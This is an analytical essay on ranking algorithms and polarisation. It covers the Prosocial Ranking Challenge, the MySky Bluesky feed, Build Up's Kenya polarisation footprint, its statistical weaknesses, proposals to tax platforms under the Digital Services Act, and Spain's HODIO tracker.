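Diverse Approval is the only one of the five algorithms that matches the Council's definition of bridging-based ranking. The two with "bridging" in their names score a post's tone rather than who approves of it. Diverse Approval had the smallest estimated effect of the five, and it reduced time on X by about half a minute a day, roughly a sixth.

This was an imperfect test of the idea, because the algorithm used a language model's guesses of how valuable an average Republican and an average Democrat would find each post, rather than real approvals, and nobody systematically checked those guesses. The estimate is also too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as that of Add News. But the evidence doesn't yet justify a certifier requiring bridging-based ranking by name. A certifier would do better to ask platforms to test their ranking and publish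 the results, as in the ninth point of the Neely code.

Rewarding a constructive tone was not enough by itself either. The only field study found no significant effect, so the Prosocial Design Network, which keeps a library of design ideas and rates the evidence for them, rates this one "Emergent" in *Upranking Civility*. The version that also pushed down hostile posts did better, but the experiment did not establish a difference between the two versions.

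If the benefit comes from pushing down hostile posts, the objection about people who are angry for good reason becomes harder to dismiss, because the algorithm demoted moral outrage, among other things. The software that judges tone also makes mistakes. The researchers dropped a classifier for "nuance" after finding that it mostly picked out long comments. Budak (2026), in a lecture also called *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, lists the reliance on toxicity scores among the project's difficulties.

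### How much of the problem is the feed?

Sceptics can point out that Americans' dislike of the opposing party was growing long before Facebook existed. They can also cite experiments run with Meta around the 2020 election. Researchers gave some users a chronological feed, removed reshared posts for others, and showed others fewer posts from like-minded sources. None of these changes had a detectable effect on polarisation. In 2026 Gauthier and colleagues switched users of X between its algorithmic and chronological feeds, and also found no change in affective polarisation.

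In its review of the evidence, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights (2021) notes that Facebook has long disputed the charge that it polarises people. According to Axios' *The anatomy of social media's mad-making machine* (2021), the review covered more than 50 studies and concluded that platforms had intensified America's divisions but had not caused them.

A second objection is that design alone can't produce civic outcomes, and the 2024 experiment gives this some support. The new feeds made people slightly warmer towards their opponents but had no detectable effect on their support for violence. Some political scientists also find little evidence that affective polarisation leads to violence or weakens support for democracy. If they are right, a platform could improve its polarisation score without changing the outcomes that matter most to peacebuilders.

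One reply to the null results is that the studies tested different changes. A chronological feed removes one kind of ranking without adding a better one, and showing users more posts from the other side may mean showing them more hostile ones. Stray, Iyer and Puig Larrauri also argue that such studies measure short-term effects on average users, while escalation takes years and often works through publishers, politicians and people who are especially vulnerable. Changing one user's feed also doesn't change the incentives of the people who write the posts.

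The project's announcement, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, gives similar reasons to expect larger effects if a platform adopted one of these algorithms. The extension couldn't change feeds on phones, where most people use social media. Less polarised users would also share less polarising material, and writers and politicians would adapt to the new ranking. One-off exercises such as quizzes and conversations reduce polarisation by an average of 5.4 points, but the effect fades, whereas a platform can run a new algorithm indefinitely.

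These predictions are plausible, and the experience of publishers like BuzzFeed supports the last of them. But nobody has measured the combined effect, and the sceptics are right that the effect measured so far is small. A platform could settle much of the dispute by changing the ranking for everyone in some regions and comparing them with the rest. Until one does, it is best to treat ranking as a modest contributor to polarisation that may be easy to fix. Stray and colleagues themselves write that changing algorithms will not be enough, and that escaping these conflicts requires changes across society.

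### MySky and the people who choose a different feed

Several members of the research team later started GreenEarth, a project that builds open-source recommendation software for Bluesky and related apps. Bluesky lets outsiders run their own feeds, so the team didn't need to persuade the company to change its algorithm.

The Council's newsletter promotes one such feed, MySky. *Now You Can Choose a Constructive Feed* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) reports that more than 60,000 people were using it by the end of August. MySky gathers posts from accounts a user follows, posts those accounts have liked, and popular posts from elsewhere. It predicts how engaging each post will be and scores how constructive it is, using Jigsaw's classifiers. The user moves a slider to decide how much each score counts, and can ask why a post appeared.

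For an independent feed, 60,000 users is a good result. Willison (2026) describes another Bluesky feed with about 72,000 users, which one person runs from a gaming computer in a living room. The 60,000 figure shows that the software works outside an experiment and that some people want it. It doesn't show how often they use it, where they set the slider or whether they feel differently about their opponents, and the Council has published no results on these questions.

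People who choose a constructive feed on MySky are probably not the ones most drawn to outrage, and anyone who wants more outrage can turn the engagement slider back up. In the 2024 experiment, by contrast, the researchers assigned the feeds at random. MySky is therefore a better demonstration of user choice, the aim of the blueprint's fifth tier, than of the claim that ranking reduces polarisation.

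The newsletter also says that different divisions matter in Philadelphia, Lagos and Karachi, and that MySky's longer-term aim is to find the real points of friction in each community. That would be closer to how peacebuilders work. The current classifiers were trained on comments from sites such as Reddit, Wikipedia and The New York Times, so they are poorly suited to finding the divisions in Karachi.

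### Video feeds, group chats and chatbots

All this research assumes that people go online to read and answer each other's public posts. In *Prosocial Design After Social Media* (November 2026), the Prosocial Design Network asks whether that is still true. It cites Meta's figures from an antitrust case, which show that people spend just 7% of their time on Instagram and 17% of their time on Facebook on posts by friends and accounts they follow. Most of the rest goes to recommended videos. It also cites Petter Törnberg and Richard Rogers, who found that posting and viewing on Facebook and X fell by nearly half between 2020 and 2024 as people moved to private groups and chatbots.

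Video feeds still rank content, so the Council's approach could apply to them. But they depend heavily on how long people watch, and Stray, Iyer and Puig Larrauri warned in 2023 that it may be impossible to rank by time spent without rewarding divisive content. A person who watches a video to the end may have loved it or been appalled by it, and a bridging algorithm has to distinguish between the two. The 2024 experiment offers little guidance on this, because its algorithms worked from text and did not re-rank videos without captions.

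Group chats have no ranking, but one of the 2023 recommendations, limiting how far a single user can spread a message, still applies to them. After WhatsApp reduced the number of groups to which a user could forward a message at once, the spread of inflammatory rumours fell sharply.

For chatbots, the design question is how they respond to a user's opinion of the other side. If a west-bank resident asks whether the east bank is stealing the water, the chatbot can agree, or it can ask what the evidence is and explain the east bank's view. In *Designed to Agree*, Slachmuijlder cites a study by Hruschka and Appel in which chatbots built to challenge users constructively, instead of simply affirming them, reduced polarisation. She wants society to decide which chatbot designs to reward, require or restrict, which would extend design governance from feeds to conversations. A company that profits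 from long conversations has a reason to prefer a chatbot that agrees with users.

The Council's members also see uses for language models in peacebuilding. Schirch, Iyer and Stray helped write *AI and the future of digital public squares* (Goldberg, Acosta-Navas and colleagues, 2026), which describes the internet and language models as the two advances that have reshaped public debate in recent decades. Tech and Social Cohesion has reported on chatbots that support peacebuilders in Sudan, and on a Jigsaw project that used Google's Gemini model to analyse the views of more than 2,500 Americans and find what they share.

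However, chatbots are harder to study than feeds. Törnberg and Rogers point out that each conversation is private, so outside researchers have no public posts to collect. They suggest interviews, close study of how the products work, and test accounts. These methods are slower than analysing millions of posts, and their results are harder to turn into a score for comparing companies.

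## Puig Larrauri's case for measuring and taxing polarisation

Puig Larrauri's 2023 proposal to tax platforms on the polarisation they produce depends on a score for comparing companies. Build Up has since developed one and tried it in Kenya.

### Polarisation as pollution

A negative externality is a cost that a producer imposes on others without paying for it. A factory upstream of a town could dump its waste in the river, keep the income from its goods and leave the residents to pay for the cleanup. A tax on each tonne would give the factory a reason to produce less waste. Carbon taxes apply the same reasoning to greenhouse gases.

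Puig Larrauri summarises her argument in ICTworks' *Negative Externalities of Digital Platforms Should Be Taxed* (2023). She says polarisation is a by-product of the pursuit of engagement, and that society bears most of the harm. She thinks companies tolerate divisive posts because reducing them is expensive, not because hatred itself is profitable. Such posts would have to make up a very large share of all content before they changed a company's engagement figures, and they drive away advertisers and invite regulation.

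Moderation and redesign both need the companies' cooperation, which she doubts they will give. A tax would charge them for polarisation whether or not they cooperate.

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that redesign is expensive. Facebook's test and the 2024 experiment both suggest that making a feed less divisive reduces engagement only slightly. If so, a small tax might be enough to get companies to redesign their feeds, but lost engagement can't fully explain why they haven't already done it.

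### Five things a government could tax

Puig Larrauri worked on the proposal with Ashoka and with Gemma Galdon Clavell of Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms. She considered a direct tax on polarisation and four proxies that a government could tax instead, because they contribute to polarisation and are easier to count.

| Tax base | Her assessment in the ICTworks summary |
|---|---|
| A measure of polarisation on the platform | The most direct option, but perhaps too hard to define and measure |
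| The databases that power recommendations | Possible, but needs research because it would also tax useful personalisation |
| Data centres | Inadequate |
| Data processes | Inadequate |
| Data brokerage, the trade in personal data | Inadequate |

In the abstract of the original paper, which she published under the name Puig, she rejects two of the proxies as "not viable or inappropriate", without naming them, but the summary describes three as inadequate for dealing with polarisation. She adds that some of these taxes might work well against other harms, such as environmental damage or violations of privacy.

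The database tax rate could rise with the amount of data, so that Facebook would pay more per additional unit than a small app. Puig Larrauri herself raises the main objection, that people value much of what personalisation gives them. The river town's app can use the same data to show the neighbour's warning to the residents most likely to react and to show them news about their own street, and a database tax would charge for both. She wants research into which kinds of personal data contribute to polarisation before any government tries such a tax.

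A direct tax avoids the problem in principle, because a platform that didn't divide people could personalise as much as it liked without paying more. Unlike a fine for leaving up a forbidden post, the tax would depend on the pattern across the whole platform. But it needs a measure that governments can defend, so she proposed a pilot. According to Ashoka's *Data Economy Lab*, the papers won a prize from the Omidyar Network, and this led to the polarisation footprint.

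### How the footprint works

*Polarization Footprint Method* (Puig Larrauri, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) divides affective polarisation into three parts. Puig Larrauri designed the method with Luke Thorburn, Caleb Gichuhi and Allan Cheboi. Iyer and Stray were among those who reviewed an early version.

Attitude polarisation is the percentage of posts and comments that stereotype, dehumanise or vilify a group, treat a person only as a member of one, or call for violence. Saying that one tribe is smarter than all the others is "definitely polarizing", while saying only that it is smart is "potentially polarizing". Both count towards the score. Saying that the tribe's members are great dancers doesn't count, and neither does simply swearing at someone. The neighbour's warning would count because it attributes bad motives to all the east-bank families. The measure can therefore detect fear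 speech that moderators would leave up.

Norm polarisation is the percentage of threads containing such language in which nobody challenges it. A reply telling the neighbour not to blame a whole community would count as a challenge, but one insulting the west bank would not, because a challenge can't itself be polarising.

Interaction polarisation measures how far a platform's users are split into clusters that see different accounts. The researchers take the 100 accounts that reached the most participants and record which of them appeared in each person's feed. They then calculate the total correlation:

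Total correlation = H(1) + H(2) + … + H(100) − H(all 100 together)

H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Suppose only two accounts exist, and each reaches half the users. If users who see one are no more or less likely to see the other, each account has an entropy of 1 bit and the pair has 2 bits, so the score is 0. If the same half of users sees both, the pair has only 1 bit and the score is 1. A high score means a researcher who knows one account in a user's feed can predict many of the others.

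### What Build Up found in Kenya

In 2025 Build Up advertised for participants on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X. It aimed for 5,000 people, 1,000 from each platform, with quotas for age, gender and province. Ashoka's *The Polarization Footprint* reports that more than 4,500 were surveyed. Each participant received 1,000 Kenyan shillings for answering a survey, installing an Android app and logging in to the platform where they had seen the advertisement. The app collected the first 100 posts in their feed and up to 100 comments on each.

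Annotators then labelled 9,773 randomly chosen posts and comments. Three people read each item, and if any thought it polarising, the whole team of eight labelled it. The majority decided, and ties went to the milder label. A classifier trained on these labels found more threads with polarising language, and two experts checked a sample from each platform for challenges. Build Up had calculated that it needed 200 threads per platform. The annotators read only text, so a hateful video with a harmless title and description would not count.

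Build Up's *The Kenya Polarization Footprint* reports these scores, with 95% confidence intervals for attitude only. Higher scores mean more polarisation, and the numbers after the semicolons are ranks.

| Platform | Attitude, % (interval) | Norm, % | Interaction | Sum of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 0.52 (0.28–0.95); 2 | 74.58; 3 | 26.9; 1 | 6 |
| Instagram | 0.36 (0.17–0.73); 1 | 77.66; 4 | 31.64; 2 | 7 |
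| TikTok | 0.53 (0.29–0.97); 3 | 73.6; 2 | 35.04; 3 | 8 |
| YouTube | 0.62 (0.35–1.08); 4 | 66.04; 1 | 48.94; 4 | 9 |
| X | 3.83 (3.07–4.78); 5 | 83.02; 5 | 62.48; 5 | 15 |

The footprint is the sum of the three ranks, and the lowest total is the best. Facebook scores 2 + 3 + 1 = 6, while X is last on all three and scores 5 + 5 + 5 = 15.

X's high attitude score is robust, because the bottom of its interval is nearly three times the top of any other platform's. Even if X and Instagram swapped places on norm polarisation, X would still be the worst with 14 points, followed by YouTube with 9.

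The order of the other four is much less certain. Facebook and TikTok differ by 0.01 percentage points on attitude. If the annotators' sample was split evenly between the platforms, each of those scores represents about ten items out of nearly 2,000, so one comment labelled differently could reverse their order. Swapping the two ranks would give Facebook 3 + 3 + 1 and TikTok 2 + 2 + 3, tying both with Instagram at 7.

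The norm scores don't separate these three platforms either. They are within about four points of each other, and with 200 threads per platform, the margin of error is plus or minus about six points. The interaction scores are further apart, but 100 accounts can appear in far more combinations than 1,000 participants could cover, so the result depends heavily on how the researchers estimate the last term of the formula.

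Another problem is that the survey results do not match the footprints of Facebook and YouTube. Participants said how warmly they felt towards people of their own and other parties, ethnic groups and religions. Users of X and Facebook were more polarised than users of the other three platforms, although Facebook had the best footprint. YouTube had the second-worst footprint but was the only platform on which fewer than 30% of users reported a negative experience. Build Up acknowledges both mismatches and plans to investigate them. The Facebook mismatch is more serious, because the survey questions were directly about the dislike between groups that the footprint is supposed to track.

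### What the footprint can establish

The attitude score measures how common polarising language was in the collected posts and comments, but it doesn't show that a platform's ranking was the reason. Kenyans who enjoy political arguments may prefer X, follow angrier accounts and see more hostility under any ranking system. The five scores also come from five different groups of people, and quotas for age, gender and province don't remove every difference between them.

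Build Up goes too far when it concludes that people who scroll through X are "most likely to become polarized". The method paper says, more carefully, that causality probably runs in many directions. To isolate the effect of ranking, researchers would need to compare similar users who see different feeds, as the experiments that alter feeds do.

Build Up estimates that Kenyans who use social media for three to nine hours a day would see at least 7 to 21 minutes of polarising content if they spent all that time on X. If they spent it on Facebook, they would see 1 to 3 minutes. Ashoka shortens this to say that an average Kenyan spends up to 21 minutes a day on polarising content, without mentioning that the figure assumes all the time is spent on X.

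Interaction polarisation counts for a third of the ranking, but it is the least convincing part of the footprint. A platform that shows football to football fans and gospel music to gospel fans would score badly even if the two groups liked each other. Puig Larrauri worried that a database tax would penalise useful personalisation, and this measure could do the same. It also fits awkwardly with the paper she wrote with Stray and Iyer, in which they doubted that separate information bubbles are what polarises people.

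### Using it under the Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million EU users to assess annually the risks their design creates, including risks to public debate and public security. *Very Large Online Platforms* (Banim 2025), which Guy Banim wrote with guidance from Puig Larrauri, sets out Build Up's proposal for using the footprint in these assessments.

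Banim suggests that auditors and researchers could adopt the footprint, and that platforms could sign a code of conduct on reducing polarisation. The European Commission could consider the score when it judges how serious a breach is and sets a fine. Platforms could also carry a label like the energy rating on a refrigerator, and public bodies could promise to limit their use of the worst-rated platforms.

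The risk assessments are the best place to start. A regulator could use a result like X's to demand an explanation from the company without first proving what caused the result, but would need stronger evidence to impose a fine. A label with five grades would be misleading if it gave Facebook and TikTok different grades based on a single comment. Europe would also need its own studies, because the Kenyan results are weak evidence of what people see in Poland or Spain.

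Banim doubts that the existing law will be enough. The first published audits lacked detail, and researchers still struggle to obtain data from platforms. Tech Policy Press' *To Curb Online Harm to Children, Tax Amplification* argues more broadly that the Digital Services Act and Britain's Online Safety Act prohibit conduct without changing the incentives that make it profitable.

Banim therefore returns to the tax. Build Up would run a study in every participating EU country, and each country would charge platforms according to their score and number of users. The recommended minimum sample for a new country is 2,500, so covering all 27 members would take 67,500 participants and trained annotators for each language. The Commission already charges large platforms a supervisory fee, and Banim thinks the same system could collect the tax. The fee is capped at 0.05% of a company's worldwide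 net income, or $50 million on an income of $100 billion, so a tax meant to change a business model would probably have to be much larger. Banim also expects political resistance, because the United States has threatened tariffs against countries that tax digital services.

### Objections to the tax

A government that accepted the footprint would still have to decide how to calculate a tax from it. The sum of ranks won't work, because if every platform halved its polarisation, the ranks would stay the same and nobody would pay less. Banim describes a different calculation, which adds the three scores themselves. On the Kenyan figures, X's total would be about 149, of which attitude polarisation contributes less than 4. If X halved its share of polarising posts and comments, its total would fall by only about 1%, so the tax would hardly reward the improvement that matters most.

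A carbon tax is simpler because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage to the climate wherever it comes from. A remark about a rival tribe is more dangerous in a tense district before an election than in a quiet one, but the footprint counts both remarks equally.

Companies would also look for easy ways to lower their scores. They could steer hostile material into videos, which the annotators don't watch, show everyone the same celebrities to reduce interaction polarisation, or plant automated replies that challenge offensive comments. Build Up's method offers some protection because it collects posts from real users' feeds instead of relying on the company's data. Annotators could watch videos too, but that would make each study slower and more expensive.

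One reader, Mark Mutahi, commented under the ICTworks article that governments should tax the "polarizer" and leave the platform alone. Build Up's own report gives this some support, since it describes heavy users who are often influential and feed the cycle of division. But Justice Everywhere's *‘Polluter Pays’*, which argues for a similar levy, points out that an offensive joke between two friends does far more harm if an algorithm shows it to millions, and that the person who posted it doesn't control what goes viral. This is a good reason to charge the company for amplification, but the footprint measures how often polarising language appears, not how much the algorithm amplified it.

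Justice Everywhere also argues that a levy preserves free speech, because it penalises companies and leaves individuals free to post. Puig Larrauri's emphasis on patterns instead of individual posts supports the same argument. It is only partly convincing, because although nobody would be punished for a post, the company would save money by making sure few people saw it. Under Build Up's rules, calling all police officers dogs is definitely polarising, so a tax could give platforms a reason to hide angry posts about police violence. Annotators independent of the government would reduce the danger of political bias, but they would still have to decide which legal speech raises a platform's tax bill.

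The economists Acemoglu and Johnson, in *The Urgent Need to Tax Digital Advertising*, avoid these problems by proposing a flat 50% tax on a company's annual digital advertising revenue above $500 million. A company that earned $1.5 billion from digital ads would pay $500 million. They would tax revenue rather than profits because multinational companies can easily move profits to low-tax countries. They want to push platforms towards subscriptions, which they think depend more on lasting quality than on holding attention by any means. Belgroun, Michel and Gandon (2025), in *No Such Thing as Free Brain Time*, similarly want to tax the capture of attention, and link excessive screen time to poorer health and weaker democracy.

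An advertising tax is much easier to administer because it needs no annotators and no definition of polarisation. It is also less precise, since a platform that stopped dividing its users but kept its advertisements would pay as much as before, and a divisive platform funded by subscriptions would pay nothing. Until the footprint is more reliable, the advertising tax is more practical, if a government accepts changing the whole business model as the goal.

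### Spain's hate and polarisation tracker

On 11 March 2026 the Spanish prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, presented HODIO, a tool whose name is short for the Spanish for "footprint of hate and polarisation". According to La Moncloa's *The Government announces new measures to combat hate in the digital environment* (2026), HODIO will combine quantitative analysis with expert review and publish results every six months. Sánchez compared it to measuring a carbon footprint, much as Puig Larrauri does.

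Ashoka, Build Up's partner, says that the prime minister's office invited Build Up to advise on developing its "hate and polarization footprint". Ashoka doesn't say what advice Build Up gave or whether the government used it. Neither La Moncloa's announcement nor the transcript of the speech mentions Build Up.

The two tools also measure different things. In *Intervención del Presidente del Gobierno en la inauguración del I Foro contra*, Sánchez (2026) said HODIO will measure the presence and amplification of hate speech. He didn't mention unchallenged comments or fragmented audiences, which make up two-thirds of Build Up's ranking. His government wants to make algorithmic amplification a crime and to hold executives criminally responsible if their platforms fail to remove illegal content, but he didn't propose a tax on the results.

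The objection about speech is stronger because HODIO operates through the government's own observatory on racism and xenophobia. In *Spain's New "Hate and Polarisation Footprint" Has a Strong Whiff of Totalitarianism*, Thunder warns that the word "measurement" makes it look scientific and objective. Sánchez made this criticism easier by saying in the same speech that hatred belongs to no single ideology, but that its use in Spain today is completely asymmetric and is the main electoral asset of some of his opponents. His examples of hate speech were much less partisan, such as messages that compare people to plagues or celebrate attacks on women.

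In November, Puga reported that the government had awarded a two-million-euro contract for the tool without open competition (*Sánchez adjudica antes de las elecciones dos millones a dedo para rastrear*, 2026). Puga writes for Libertad Digital, a news site critical of Sánchez. The tool will search messages, images and videos for offensive or discriminatory language and rank the platforms. Covering video would fill a gap in Build Up's method, but there is no public sign of results yet.
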